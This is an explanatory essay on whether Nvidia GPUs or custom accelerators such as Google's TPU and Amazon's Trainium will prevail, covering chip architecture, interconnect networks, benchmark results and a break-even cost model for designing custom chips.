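# GPUs or custom chips: how the spread of AI and the pace of its progress decide which hardware prevails

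## The chips, the buyers and the claim

Artificial intelligence runs mostly on two families of chips. The graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a general-purpose parallel processor. Nvidia sells GPUs to any buyer, along with its own networking and software, and AMD is a smaller rival. A custom accelerator is a chip that one large company designs mainly for its own work, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) or Amazon's Trainium. The industry usually calls these chips application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), though most are programmable. Many analysts think GPUs will keep their position if AI spreads to many buyers and keeps changing, but lose it if a few giant companies do most of the buying or if progress stalls.

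### What an accelerator does

An AI model consists of a large collection of numbers, its weights, and running the model means multiplying grids of weights by grids of other numbers that stand for text, images or sound. Multiplying one grid of 1,000 by 1,000 by another takes a billion multiplications. Few of them depend on the result of another, so a chip that performs many thousands at once finishes long before an ordinary processor with a few dozen cores. An AI accelerator is a chip built for this job, with a large block of multiplying circuits at its centre. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the block hold the weights and feed them in, and one edge of the chip carries links to other accelerators, because the largest models do not fit on a single chip. The analyst Dylan Patel described this layout in *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a 2026 podcast interview by the venture-capital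 firm Sequoia, and noted that Nvidia's chips, the TPU and Trainium all share it.

Training builds the model by running text through it, comparing its prediction of the next word with the actual word, adjusting the weights slightly to improve the prediction, and repeating this over trillions of words. Thousands of accelerators do this in sync for weeks or months, so the links between them matter about as much as the chips.

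Inference means running the finished model for users. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the weights from memory again. If a model has 100 gigabytes of weights and the memory delivers 5,000 gigabytes a second, a lone user gets at most 50 tokens a second, however fast the multiplying circuits are. When the chip serves many users together, each reading of the weights serves all of them. Patel gave Sequoia an imaginary example in which a piece of hardware might serve either 100 users at 10 tokens a second each (1,000 in total) or a single user at 250. The fast service then costs four times as much per token, and some customers will pay it because the time of the person waiting is expensive. Inference is therefore already several jobs, and one chip may not be the best at all of them. Gaurav Gupta of the research firm Gartner,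 in Tech Brew's *Can custom AI chips challenge Nvidia?* (November 2025), expected inference to take perhaps 85 or 90 per cent of AI spending in the end.

A GPU combines matrix-multiplying units with thousands of small programmable cores, a legacy of its origin in computer graphics. Nvidia connects GPUs in groups of up to 72, in which each can reach any other through a switch. A TPU relies on a few large matrix units, and Google links as many as 8,000 TPUs without switches, so data often pass through other chips. Amazon's Trainium also relies on large matrix units. Amazon rents it through its cloud to customers including Anthropic and OpenAI. Patel estimates the rent at less than $10 billion a year per gigawatt of power, while GPUs rented for $12 billion to $13 billion before the shortages of 2026.

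### From design file to data centre

Nvidia designs its chips and has other companies make them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described this supply chain in an April 2026 question to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia sends a design file to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which makes the processors and switch chips and packages them with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A contract manufacturer in Taiwan assembles the racks.

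A company that wants its own chip usually hires a design partner to help turn its requirements into something a factory can make. Broadcom is the most prominent, and Marvell does similar work. Tech Brew lists Google, Meta and ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, among Broadcom's customers, and OpenAI announced a deal with Broadcom in October 2025. According to Dylan Patel, Google has three separate TPU programmes with different architectures, one with Broadcom and another with the Taiwanese designer MediaTek. The same company, TSMC, makes both GPUs and TPUs, and Stratechery's *Google, Nvidia, and OpenAI*, a December 2025 essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, raises the possibility that TSMC is "the real decision maker".

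The finished hardware goes to hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, run data centres on the largest scale. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nebius, are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Among the frontier labs, which train the most capable models, OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind uses Google's.

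These roles overlap a good deal. Google designs chips, sells cloud services and owns a frontier lab. Patel told Sequoia that in 2026 Google was also paying Elon Musk's xAI $11 an hour per GPU to rent Nvidia hardware. He said Anthropic trains mostly on TPUs and serves its users largely from Trainium and GPUs. These companies can't be sorted into a GPU camp and a custom-chip camp, so a forecast that depends on sorting them that way will go wrong early.

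### The claim

Dylan Patel stated the claim in August 2025 in *Dylan Patel*, a podcast episode from the venture-capital firm a16z about how custom chips from Google, Amazon and Meta could reshape the market (Patel, Price-Wright and colleagues, 2025). He argued that custom chips gain if AI development stays concentrated in a few companies, and that Nvidia gains if it disperses. Patel has an interest in making claims that attract attention, since his firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on the subject. The firm's public benchmarks also rely on donated hardware and on the cooperation of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so it depends on companies on both sides of the contest.

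Patel restated the claim to Sequoia in 2026, more bluntly and in two parts. He said Huang is "screwed" if the only models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and equally so if only hyperscalers build computing capacity. Patel thinks this is why Nvidia supports neoclouds, new labs and Chinese developers, since Huang wants a "multipolar world". Either condition could hold without the other. Three labs might rent from thirty neoclouds, or ten thousand companies might run their own models in three hyperscalers' data centres, on whatever chips those hyperscalers prefer to offer.

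The reasoning rests on the fixed cost of a custom chip, which is expensive to develop, takes several attempts to get right, as Gupta told Tech Brew, and needs its own software. A company with enormous demand can spread that cost over many chips, but a company with a few racks cannot, so it buys something that already works. Thompson reached a similar conclusion by looking at software. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, holds customers because their code and their engineers' skills depend on it. But a hyperscaler's chief executive can order engineers to work around CUDA, and the effort is worthwhile when budgets run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Thompson's general rule in Stratechery is that such a barrier is stronger when there are more separate purchasers. He cites AMD's rise in ordinary server processors, which came through hyperscalers that rewrote their low-level software to run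 equally well on AMD and Intel, while corporate and government buyers stayed with Intel. He also conceded that the biggest companies have the most varied work, for which flexible GPUs are most useful, so the buyers most able to leave Nvidia also have a reason not to leave entirely.

The other half of the claim is that bespoke hardware gains if AI stagnates, because the models it is designed for stop changing. Patel argues from the opposite case, in which AI keeps changing quickly. He told Sequoia that people at the labs do not know what model architecture they will be using in a year, and that a breakthrough that replaced one component could change which hardware is best. That makes a five-year investment in a specialised chip a gamble. In *Dylan Patel* (2026), an interview for the investor Matt Turck's podcast, he said that a chip designer has to aim at where AI will be in two years. Alvin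 Nguyen of the research firm Forrester likewise told Tech Brew that with innovation this fast, a buyer does not want to be "nailed down to any technology for too long".

That argument only partly supports the claim that custom chips will win if progress stagnates. If models stop changing, one good reason against custom chips disappears, but the savings must still cover the cost of designing them, and Nvidia can still cut its prices. Patel himself expects no outright winner. He thinks every large company will keep a chip programme going, with Google eventually deploying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth a year, and that a big market for general-purpose chips will remain.

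### What "pace" can mean

Discussions of the pace of AI progress conflate improvements in GPUs, changes in what models need from hardware, and growth in what AI can do. Each affects the competition between GPUs and custom chips differently, and any one can stop while the others continue.

Nvidia releases an improved GPU roughly once a year. On SemiAnalysis's benchmark, moving from the Hopper generation to Blackwell improved performance roughly thirtyfold on a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, when engineers tuned each deployment as far as they could. Even if AI models stopped changing, a custom chip would still have to compete with the GPU on sale when it leaves the factory, which may be a generation or two beyond the one on sale when its design began.

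Workload change means change in the operations that models require, such as a new form of attention (the step in which a model relates each word to the others) or a different size of matrix. DeepSeek builds its models from many sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few work on any one token. It chose the dimensions of the experts in its V3 model to suit Hopper. Patel told Sequoia that TPUs run DeepSeek's models badly, although he considers the TPU an excellent chip and Google trains and runs its own leading models on it. A change in workload can make a chip less valuable without making any model more capable. Chip designers have a fixed target only when progress in this sense stagnates.

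Progress in AI affects which hardware prevails by raising demand for computing. In the Sequoia interview, recorded the day Anthropic released its Fable and Mythos 5 models, Patel argued that the amount of useful work models could do had grown faster over the previous seven or eight months than the world's stock of computing hardware. Rental prices, he said, had risen as a result. In such a shortage, even an owner of TPUs rents GPUs, and almost any working accelerator finds a customer. That supports Nvidia's prices, but over a longer period the growth in demand also funds Nvidia's competitors, because a larger market has room for more specialised products. Patel said in Turck's interview that Nvidia won by betting on the widest range of things models might need, but that the workload is now so large that specialised designs can bring tenfold gains in certain areas.

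In 2026 AI's abilities grew very quickly, yet language models still generate text one token after another. Patel had described this in February as the one feature of future models that everybody more or less agreed on. Rapid progress of that sort leaves some of the requirements for chips unchanged. If abilities stopped improving, engineers might rework their models to save money, and the requirements would change again.

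### What "keeping their position" can mean

"Prevail" also needs a careful definition. It could mean that GPUs keep their share of the world's AI computing capacity, that they keep their share of AI chip revenue, or that Nvidia keeps its profit margin on them.

Capacity share counts the computing work done, regardless of who owns the chip. Revenue share leaves out some of that work. When Google installs a TPU in its own data centre, it pays Broadcom and TSMC but sells the chip to no one, so revenue figures omit what Nvidia would have charged for the same computing. Margin is the share of the sale price left after the cost of making the product. Patel puts Nvidia's margin at 75 per cent or more, so it charges at least four times what its chips cost to make. He reckons they have to be two to four times better than a customer's own chips to justify that price.

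An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing, 80 on GPUs and 20 on custom chips. A unit of GPU computing costs Nvidia $1 to make and sells for $4, while a unit on custom chips costs its owner $2. In one case, Nvidia cuts its price by 30 per cent to keep its customers. In another, it holds its price while the market doubles and custom chips take half of the growth.

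| | GPU share of capacity | GPU share of revenue | Nvidia's gross margin | Nvidia's gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 89% | 75% | $240 |
| Price cut of 30% | 80% | 85% | 64% | $144 |
| Market doubles, price holds | 65% | 79% | 75% | $390 |

With the price cut, Nvidia keeps its share of capacity but loses two-fifths of its gross profit. When the market doubles, it earns over 60 per cent more even though its share falls on both measures.

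A price cut like this may already have happened. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had saved about 30 per cent on its computing fleet through the threat of competition from TPUs, before it had deployed any. Thompson likewise calls TPUs' long-term threat to Nvidia "margin dilution", and doubts that, while everyone is short of computing, one kind of chip must lose for the other to win.

Nvidia could also do well if specialised chips gain ground on GPUs, because some of those chips will be its own. Patel told Turck that Nvidia had stopped presenting one GPU as the answer to everything. It had announced a separate chip, the CPX, for processing long prompts. Through a licensing deal, it had also taken on the technology and staff of Groq, a start-up whose chips generate text very fast.

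## What a chip gains and loses by specialising

Specialised chips such as Groq's, Google's and Amazon's get much of their advantage from moving data less. Fetching a number can take far more energy than multiplying it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. Those figures describe an old manufacturing process, so the exact ratio no longer holds, but the survey maintains that newer processes have not closed the gap. An efficient accelerator therefore has to reuse each number many times after fetching it. GPUs and TPUs both do this, in different ways.

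### One multiplication on two chips

The matrix unit of a TPU is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers in which each cell passes numbers to its neighbours at every tick of the clock. Suppose a two-by-two array has to multiply the row (2, 3) by a matrix of weights with 1 and 4 in the top row and 5 and 6 in the bottom row. Each cell first loads one weight and keeps it. On the first tick, the 2 enters the top-left cell, which multiplies it by 1, sends the result down and passes the original 2 to the right. On the second tick, the 3 enters the bottom-left cell, which multiplies it by 5 and adds the 2 from above to give 17, the first answer. Meanwhile the top-right cell multiplies 2 by 4 and sends 8 down. On the third tick, the bottom-right cell computes 3 × 6 + 8 = 26, the second answer. Another row of inputs can follow one tick behind the first, so a long stream of rows keeps every cell busy.

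None of the intermediate results went to memory, and no cell needed a new instruction for each step. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes a chip that works on the same principle, reading data once and passing it through thousands of arithmetic units. The saving grows with the width of the array. An array 256 cells wide performs 65,536 multiplications per clock cycle, while 256 inputs enter at one edge and 256 sums leave at another. That is 128 multiplications for every number that crosses an edge, compared with 64 for an array 128 cells wide.

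A GPU does the same job with many small processors. The program divides the answer into tiles of, say, 128 by 128 numbers and gives each tile to one processor. The processor copies a strip of each input matrix from high-bandwidth memory into a small memory of its own. Its tensor unit, a block of multipliers, multiplies the strips and adds the result to a running total. The processor repeats these steps until it has used all the strips. Threads, streams of instructions that the GPU runs in bundles of 32, direct this work. A scheduler keeps many bundles ready and switches to another when one is waiting for data.

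Schedulers, instruction decoders and the large stores of temporary values that threads need use chip area and energy but do no multiplication. A TPU can omit much of this hardware because its compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, sets most of the order of work in advance. This leaves more of the chip for multipliers and memory.

But the two designs have become more alike. According to *AWS Challenger*, an analysis by Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) for SemiAnalysis, Nvidia added tensor units to its GPUs with Volta in 2017, a unit that moves whole tiles between memory and processor with Hopper, and a dedicated memory for running totals with Blackwell. Nvidia also removed many of the graphics circuits. Amazon built Trainium around tiles from the start, and Chen and colleagues credit that design and Amazon's cheap supply chain for the chip's low cost per token.

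Claims of very large savings often compare custom chips with ordinary processors rather than with GPUs. In *AI Chip Architectures*, Peake recalls a lecture in which the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson reported that the first TPU had 29 times the throughput of an ordinary processor and 80 times its energy efficiency. A GPU with tensor units already has most of that advantage, so a TPU improves on it by much less.

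### Work that does not come in neat blocks

Besides multiplying large matrices, a language model has to look up rows in tables, send each token to the right experts, and handle requests of very different lengths. In these operations, what the chip must fetch or compute next depends on the data, so a compiler cannot plan everything beforehand.

Variable length is the simplest case. Suppose four requests of 200, 300, 500 and 1,000 tokens arrive together. If the compiler has prepared only one program, for 1,000 tokens, the chip processes 4,000 positions to handle 2,000 tokens. If it has prepared programs for 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, each request can use the smallest one that fits, and the chip processes 2,304 positions, 87 per cent of them useful. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) describes this sorting by size as a common remedy that makes the serving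 software more complicated. The alternatives are to compile again whenever a new shape arrives, which causes long delays, or to use a compiler that accepts any shape but may produce slower code.

A GPU handles irregular work better because its threads can compute addresses and take different branches while the program runs. When one bundle of threads waits for scattered data, the scheduler can run another. Xu and colleagues point out that uneven loads and scattered memory access slow GPUs too, that starting many small kernels wastes time, and that one long kernel can hold up urgent requests behind it. Even so, a GPU will usually run an awkward operation at a tolerable speed, even if its designers didn't plan for it.

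Google adds circuits for particular kinds of irregular work. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes examples in two chips. The TPU 8t, meant mainly for training, has a unit named SparseCore for looking up scattered rows in large tables, and a vector unit that handles steps such as normalisation while the matrix unit keeps multiplying. In the TPU 8i, meant mainly for inference, Google replaced the previous generation's SparseCores with a unit that combines results from different cores. Google claims this cuts the delay of such on-chip operations to a fifth. Each circuit recovers some of the efficiency lost to irregular work, provided that the designers guessed correctly which irregular work would matter.

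### When a matrix does not fit the grid

The width of a systolic array also determines which matrices it handles efficiently. If a weight matrix has one dimension of 384 and the array is 256 wide, the first 256 columns fill the array and the remaining 128 fill half of it. The compiler pads the matrix with zeros up to 512, so on average only 384/512, or 75 per cent, of the array does useful work. If both dimensions are 384, the useful share falls to 0.75 × 0.75, or 56 per cent.

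On an array 128 wide, no multipliers sit idle, because 384 is three times 128. The larger array covers the matrix in four passes, two across and two down, while the smaller needs nine. But four small arrays have as many multipliers as one large one, and by sharing the nine passes they finish in the time of two and a quarter, about 1.8 times as fast as the large array for this matrix.

Google nonetheless widened its arrays from 128 to 256 with the Trillium generation in late 2024, which quadrupled the multiplications each array could do per tick. Most large models lose little from the change. For example, a dimension of 8,320, which is a multiple of 128 but not of 256, needs padding only to 8,448, which wastes 1.5 per cent. The loss is serious for small matrices, such as those in models that divide their work among many small experts. GPUs also have to round up to whole tiles, but their programmers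 can choose among several tile sizes, and the tiles are often smaller. A lab that controls both model and chip can avoid the problem by choosing dimensions that fit.

### Networks between chips

When a model is too large for one chip, designers face a similar choice between a flexible network and one that suits a particular pattern of traffic. In Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's current system, each GPU has 3 terabytes a second of bandwidth within its rack, a switched group of 72 GPUs. Traffic to other racks uses another network, which gives each GPU 0.45 terabytes a second, less than a sixth as much.

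Google connects 9,600 of its TPU 8t chips in one group. The network is a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip has direct links to six neighbours and the ends of every row join to form a ring. Data for a distant chip travel through the chips in between, in hops from one chip to the next. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that the longest route in a smaller torus, of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops, because a message never has to travel more than halfway round any ring.

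In that torus, a message to a random chip makes about eight hops on average and takes up capacity on eight links. If every chip sends data to every other at once, each can therefore sustain only about an eighth of its total link bandwidth. A switched group avoids this loss. But the torus carries traffic between neighbours at full speed, without expensive switches to read and direct every packet. Training a model whose layers all take part in every prediction can mostly be done by sending data between neighbours.

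Google does use optical circuit switches, which set up a path of light between two parts of the network and leave it in place, without reading the data that pass along it. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes how Google uses these switches to divide the 9,600 chips into groups of almost any shape and to swap in a spare when a chip fails. "Switchless" therefore means that no switches direct individual packets between chips.

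Models with many experts create the traffic that a torus handles worst, because a token on any chip may need an expert on any other. Google therefore replaced the torus for the TPU 8i with a network it calls Boardfly. Four chips form a board, eight boards form a group, and optical links join 36 groups. The longest route among 1,024 chips falls from 16 hops to seven, and Google claims up to 50 per cent lower latency on communication-heavy work. Amazon has also moved towards linking more chips together. SemiAnalysis reported that Trainium2 linked 64 chips in a 4 by 4 by 4 torus, with a longest route of six hops, and a Trainium3 system links 144 chips.

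A large group of chips is most useful for training. For inference, 72 Rubin GPUs together already have 20.7 terabytes of memory, while a model with a trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up half a terabyte.

### The current chips

The table compares individual chips. Arithmetic speed is in petaFLOPS, each a million billion operations a second, with a multiplication and an addition counting as two operations. The number of bits is the precision of the numbers, and a chip can do more operations a second on shorter ones. The Rubin figures come from NVIDIA's specifications, except for power, which is an early estimate from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*. The TPU figures come from Gupta and Mugazambi, and the Trainium3 figures come from Introl's *Amazon's Trainium3 throws down the gauntlet in the AI chip wars*. All are the makers' peak figures, and real work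 reaches only part of them.

| Chip | Arithmetic, petaFLOPS | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power per chip | Chips in one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | 35 at 4 bits; 17.5 at 8 bits | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | about 1.8 kW | 72 |
| Google TPU 8t | 12.6 at 4 bits | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | – | 9,600 |
| Google TPU 8i | 10.1 at 4 bits | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | – | up to 1,152 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2.5 at 8 bits | 144 GB | – | – | 144 |

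Rubin is much faster per chip, but a buyer pays for chips, power and buildings together, so a chip with a third of the speed may still be the better purchase if it is cheap enough. Nvidia estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the power for other equipment. Gupta and Mugazambi give the TPUs' efficiency only as up to twice the performance per watt of the previous generation, so it can't be compared directly with Rubin's.

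What counts as one "chip" also varies. Google's TPU 8i Max, announced in November 2026, puts two chips in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*. Google Cloud says it has twice the arithmetic throughput and bandwidth of the 8i, which works out at about 20 petaFLOPS and 17 terabytes a second. That brings the package close to Rubin in bandwidth with no change in the underlying design.

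Makers also revise their figures. Wccftech earlier listed Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes a second, and Nvidia now lists 19.2. Rubin's advertised speed of 50 petaFLOPS applies only when the chip can skip zeros in the data. Nvidia describes Rubin as in full production, while Google Cloud still marked its eighth-generation TPUs "coming soon" after the November announcement.

Dividing a chip's arithmetic speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must perform on each byte it reads to stay fully busy. That number is about 1,820 for Rubin and 1,930 for the TPU 8t, but only about 1,170 for the TPU 8i. When a model with 4-bit weights generates text, each byte from memory holds two weights, and each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per user, making four operations per byte per user. Rubin would therefore need about 455 simultaneous users to keep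 all its multipliers busy, and the TPU 8i about 290. With fewer users, memory bandwidth limits the speed and some multipliers sit idle.

Long conversations make the shortage of bandwidth worse. The model keeps a separate cache of intermediate results for each user's text, so serving more users together does not reduce how much cache must be read for each one. Patel and Singh calculate that a Llama model with 70 billion weights needs about 43 gigabytes of cache for one user with 128,000 tokens of text. The weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but all users share them. Google accordingly gave the 8i more bandwidth than the 8t and three times as much fast memory on the chip itself. Tom's Hardware reports that the 8t has 11.5 per cent less memory bandwidth than its predecessor, because Google chose slower and cheaper memory. Designing two chips let Google make a different compromise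 for each job, whereas a single chip would carry circuits that one of the jobs seldom used.

### Eight platforms on the same test bench

Specifications do not show how much of this a real model can use. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight platforms: Nvidia's A100 and H100, AMD's MI300X, Google's TPU v5e, Intel's Gaudi 1, and chips from Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq. The team came from Harvard and from Meta, which buys GPUs and designs its own chips. It timed models and single operations on physical machines where it could, used online services for some tests on SambaNova and Groq, and recorded power with meters and the makers' tools. It also calculated how each platform would handle workloads too large for the test machines.

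With a small Llama model of 8 billion weights and few users, the specialised chips were much faster than the H100. Cerebras took 23 per cent of the H100's time per token, Groq 30 per cent and SambaNova 49 per cent. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer. Its chips and Groq's hold the weights in SRAM, a fast memory on the chip. SRAM delivers data far more quickly than the H100's HBM but takes up much more room per byte, so each Groq chip holds only 0.23 gigabytes, against 80 for an H100.

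That small capacity was a drawback with a larger model. Golden and colleagues calculated that a Llama model with 70 billion weights needs from two to 576 accelerators, depending on the platform. Groq offered one of the best combinations of speed and energy use when they assumed that communication between chips took no time, but not when they included that time. Cerebras did best with few users, while SambaNova, the MI300X, the TPU and the H100 offered better combinations with many. No platform was best across all model sizes, text lengths and numbers of users.

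The power readings also show that specialised chips can use a lot of energy while idle. Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs drew about 20 per cent of their rated maximum power when idle, Gaudi 30 per cent, SambaNova 40 and Cerebras 80. Cerebras matched the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s only when it was busy at least 34 per cent of the time. Such a machine therefore suits a company with steady demand better than one whose demand comes in bursts, which would pay for a lot of electricity while the machine sat idle.

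Tests of single operations gave the most extreme results. Groq multiplied matrices 14 times as fast as an H100 and computed one over a square root 300 times as fast, but it did not support the standard attention operation. SambaNova beat an A100 by 12 per cent on attention but was up to seven times slower on simple functions such as the sine. Getting models to run was the hardest part of the study. Loading a Llama model onto nine Groq racks took about a year and a half of coordination, and only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand ran.

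These results are weak evidence about the contest between Nvidia and Google in 2026, because the chips tested are old. The A100 dates from 2020, Gaudi 1 is the first of its line, and the TPU v5e is three generations behind the TPU 8i, which has 18 times its memory and ten times its bandwidth. The study also lacked power readings for the TPU, so it cannot show whether a systolic array uses less energy than a GPU. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis found that Trainium3 and TPUs matched or beat Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell system, on the cost of generating tokens. The older study is more useful for its general pattern, which is that a chip gains a lot on work that suits it and loses sharply on work just outside that range.

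### A scale of specialisation

GPUs are at the flexible end of the scale. They run almost any parallel program, including scientific simulations, and a programmer can add a new operation by writing a kernel. TPUs and Trainium, which come next, are also programmable, and Google offers a language for writing TPU kernels, but their hardware works best on large, regular matrix operations. They suit many kinds of neural networks, and a new model will usually run well on them if it still consists mostly of large matrix multiplications.

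Some chips specialise in a job rather than a type of model. Groq's are for inference, and Amazon's newest chip, Trainium3SR, has a similar purpose. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes it as an SRAM-based chip for generating text with little delay. *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese report from Amazon's annual conference, says that it produces 2,200 tokens a second with a model that Amazon designed alongside it. Amazon is also still developing broader chips. Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, should have ten times the computing performance of Trainium3 and twice its memory, in groups of up to 1,152 chips. Google likewise introduced four TPU systems in 2026, according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). Nvidia also sells racks of Groq chips to work beside its GPUs. A large company can therefore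 use chips with different degrees of specialisation and send each job to the one that suits it.

Some chips are even more specialised, designed only for transformers, the family of models behind today's language models. Patel and Singh name Etched and d-Matrix among the start-ups designing them. Such a chip can devote nearly all its area to the few operations that transformers repeat, and drop circuits that other networks would need. It can still load new weights, so it can run many different transformers. If a new model includes an operation that the chip lacks, an ordinary processor beside it has to do that step, and sending data back and forth may take as much time as the chip had saved. Peake's list of designs that have won substantial deployment contains GPUs, systolic arrays, Cerebras and Groq, but no transformer-only chip.

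In the most specialised chips, designers build one model's weights into the circuits. The chip doesn't have to fetch weights from memory, which saves energy and removes the main limit on how fast it can generate text. On Rubin, that limit would be 4,800 tokens a second for a single user of a model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits each, or 4 gigabytes. But the owner of a chip with built-in weights cannot load a better model when one appears, and even a modest revision of the weights requires manufacturing new chips.

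## When designing a chip costs less than buying GPUs

A company that designs its own chip has to pay for engineers, design software, prototypes and the masks the factory uses to print the circuits, whether it makes a thousand copies or a million. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) puts these costs at about $80 million in 2018 for a chip on a leading manufacturing process. An AI accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, a network and software of its own. A company that buys GPUs avoids these costs but pays Nvidia's profit on each one.

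### The break-even volume

Suppose a custom chip does a fraction r of the work of a GPU, so that N custom chips replace rN GPUs. Each GPU costs its price, p, plus other lifetime costs, o, for electricity, cooling, networking, upkeep and a share of the building. Each custom chip costs c from the supplier, plus the same o. Designing the generation costs F, once. The two options cost the same when

F + N(c + o) = rN(p + o)

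and solving for N gives the break-even volume:

N = F / (r(p + o) − c − o)

The bottom of the fraction is the saving on each custom chip. If it is zero or negative, no volume is large enough.

To illustrate the formula, suppose the design costs $1 billion, a GPU $40,000, a custom chip $18,000, and everything else $20,000 per chip. A GPU then costs $60,000 over its life and a custom chip $38,000. If a custom chip does 80 per cent of a GPU's work, ten custom chips costing $380,000 in total can replace eight GPUs costing $480,000. That saves $10,000 per custom chip, so it takes 100,000 custom chips to recover the design cost.

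| Work relative to a GPU (r) | Saving per custom chip | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $22,000 | about 45,000 |
| 0.8 | $10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.7 | $4,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.6 | −$2,000 | never |

The custom chip costs less than half as much as the GPU, but it never saves money if it does only 60 per cent of the GPU's work. Every chip needs power, cooling and space, and slower chips raise these costs because the same work takes more chips. With these costs included, the custom chip has to do more than 63 per cent of a GPU's work to save money, rather than more than 45 per cent.

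Close to that threshold, slightly overestimating a chip's performance is very expensive. A chip that does 65 per cent of a GPU's work breaks even at a million units, four times as many as one that does 70 per cent. Doubling the design cost only doubles the break-even volume. A company can estimate its design budget fairly well in advance, but it does not know how much work the chip will do in practice until engineers run real models on it.

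The design cost should also include failures. In their April 2026 interview, Huang reminded Dwarkesh Patel how many ASICs companies had cancelled. If half of all programmes fail after spending their full budget, each success has to repay $2 billion, and the break-even volume at r = 0.8 rises to 200,000. The GPU price in the formula is what the buyer pays after bargaining. Without counting failures, a discount from $40,000 to $32,000 would raise the break-even volume at r = 0.8 from 100,000 to about 278,000.

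The largest orders are well above these volumes. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported in *TPUv7*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that Anthropic had agreed to take a million of Google's Ironwood TPUs, the generation before the TPU 8t and 8i. A $1 billion design adds $1,000 to the cost of each chip in an order of a million. In an order of 20,000 it adds $50,000 to each, more than the price of the GPU in the example. The design cost keeps small buyers from designing their own chips, but for the biggest buyers, whether a custom chip beats a GPU depends almost entirely on what each chip costs and how much work it does.

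### The profit that design partners take

Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Huang that, to be worthwhile, a big buyer's own chip "just needs to be not more than 70% worse" than a GPU, because the buyer is paying Nvidia a 70 per cent margin. Huang replied that suppliers of ASICs, such as Broadcom, earn margins of 65 per cent, and questioned how much the buyer would really save.

With a 70 per cent margin, the $40,000 GPU costs Nvidia $12,000 to make. If a company could get its own chip for $12,000 and had no other costs, the chip would break even by doing 30 per cent of the GPU's work. But with $20,000 of other costs per chip, the custom chip comes to $32,000 and the GPU to $60,000, so the custom chip has to do at least 53 per cent of the GPU's work to break even, before counting the cost of designing it.

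Huang's reply changes the result much more. If the design partner takes a 65 per cent margin on a chip that costs $12,000 to make, the buyer pays about $34,300, only 14 per cent less than for the GPU. The chip then has to do more than 90 per cent of a GPU's work. Even if it does as much work as the GPU, the buyer needs 175,000 chips to recover a design cost of $1 billion.

A margin of 65 per cent is close to what Broadcom earns on its semiconductors. Broadcom (2026) reported a gross profit of $22.2 billion on revenue of $29.6 billion for the quarter to 2 August 2026, leaving out share-based pay and some costs of past acquisitions. That is a margin of 75 per cent, but it includes Broadcom's very profitable software business. In Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the company's earnings call, the finance chief, Amie Thuener, first gives the margin on semiconductors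 as 76 per cent and later corrects it to 67. The accounts fit the corrected figure, since software made a gross profit of $8.2 billion on revenue of $8.75 billion, a margin of 94 per cent. That leaves a gross profit of $14 billion on $20.8 billion of chip sales.

Custom chips probably earn somewhat less than that average. Thuener said they lower Broadcom's margin, partly because they contain more and more memory. For the following quarter, Broadcom forecast $5.3 billion more in chip sales, nearly all from AI, and an overall margin of 73 per cent. If software keeps its 94 per cent margin, the additional chip sales would earn about 62 per cent. This is only a rough guide to the margin on custom chips, because those sales also include network switches, but it is close to Huang's figure.

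But his conclusion does not follow, because a margin is a share of the price, and the price can be much lower. A custom chip that costs $6,300 to make sells for $18,000 at a 65 per cent margin. Leaving out general-purpose circuits can lower the manufacturing cost, although an AI chip still needs expensive memory.

Patel, Xie and Nishball point out that Google pays Broadcom a high margin on TPUs, while Nvidia earns its profit on the whole system, including ordinary processors, switches, network cards, memory and cables. If the chip costs $12,000 to make in both cases and the surrounding equipment costs $6,000, Nvidia's system sells for $60,000 at a 70 per cent margin on everything. A company that pays a 65 per cent margin on its custom chip and buys the other equipment at cost pays about $40,300, roughly a third less, even though the two suppliers' margins are nearly the same.

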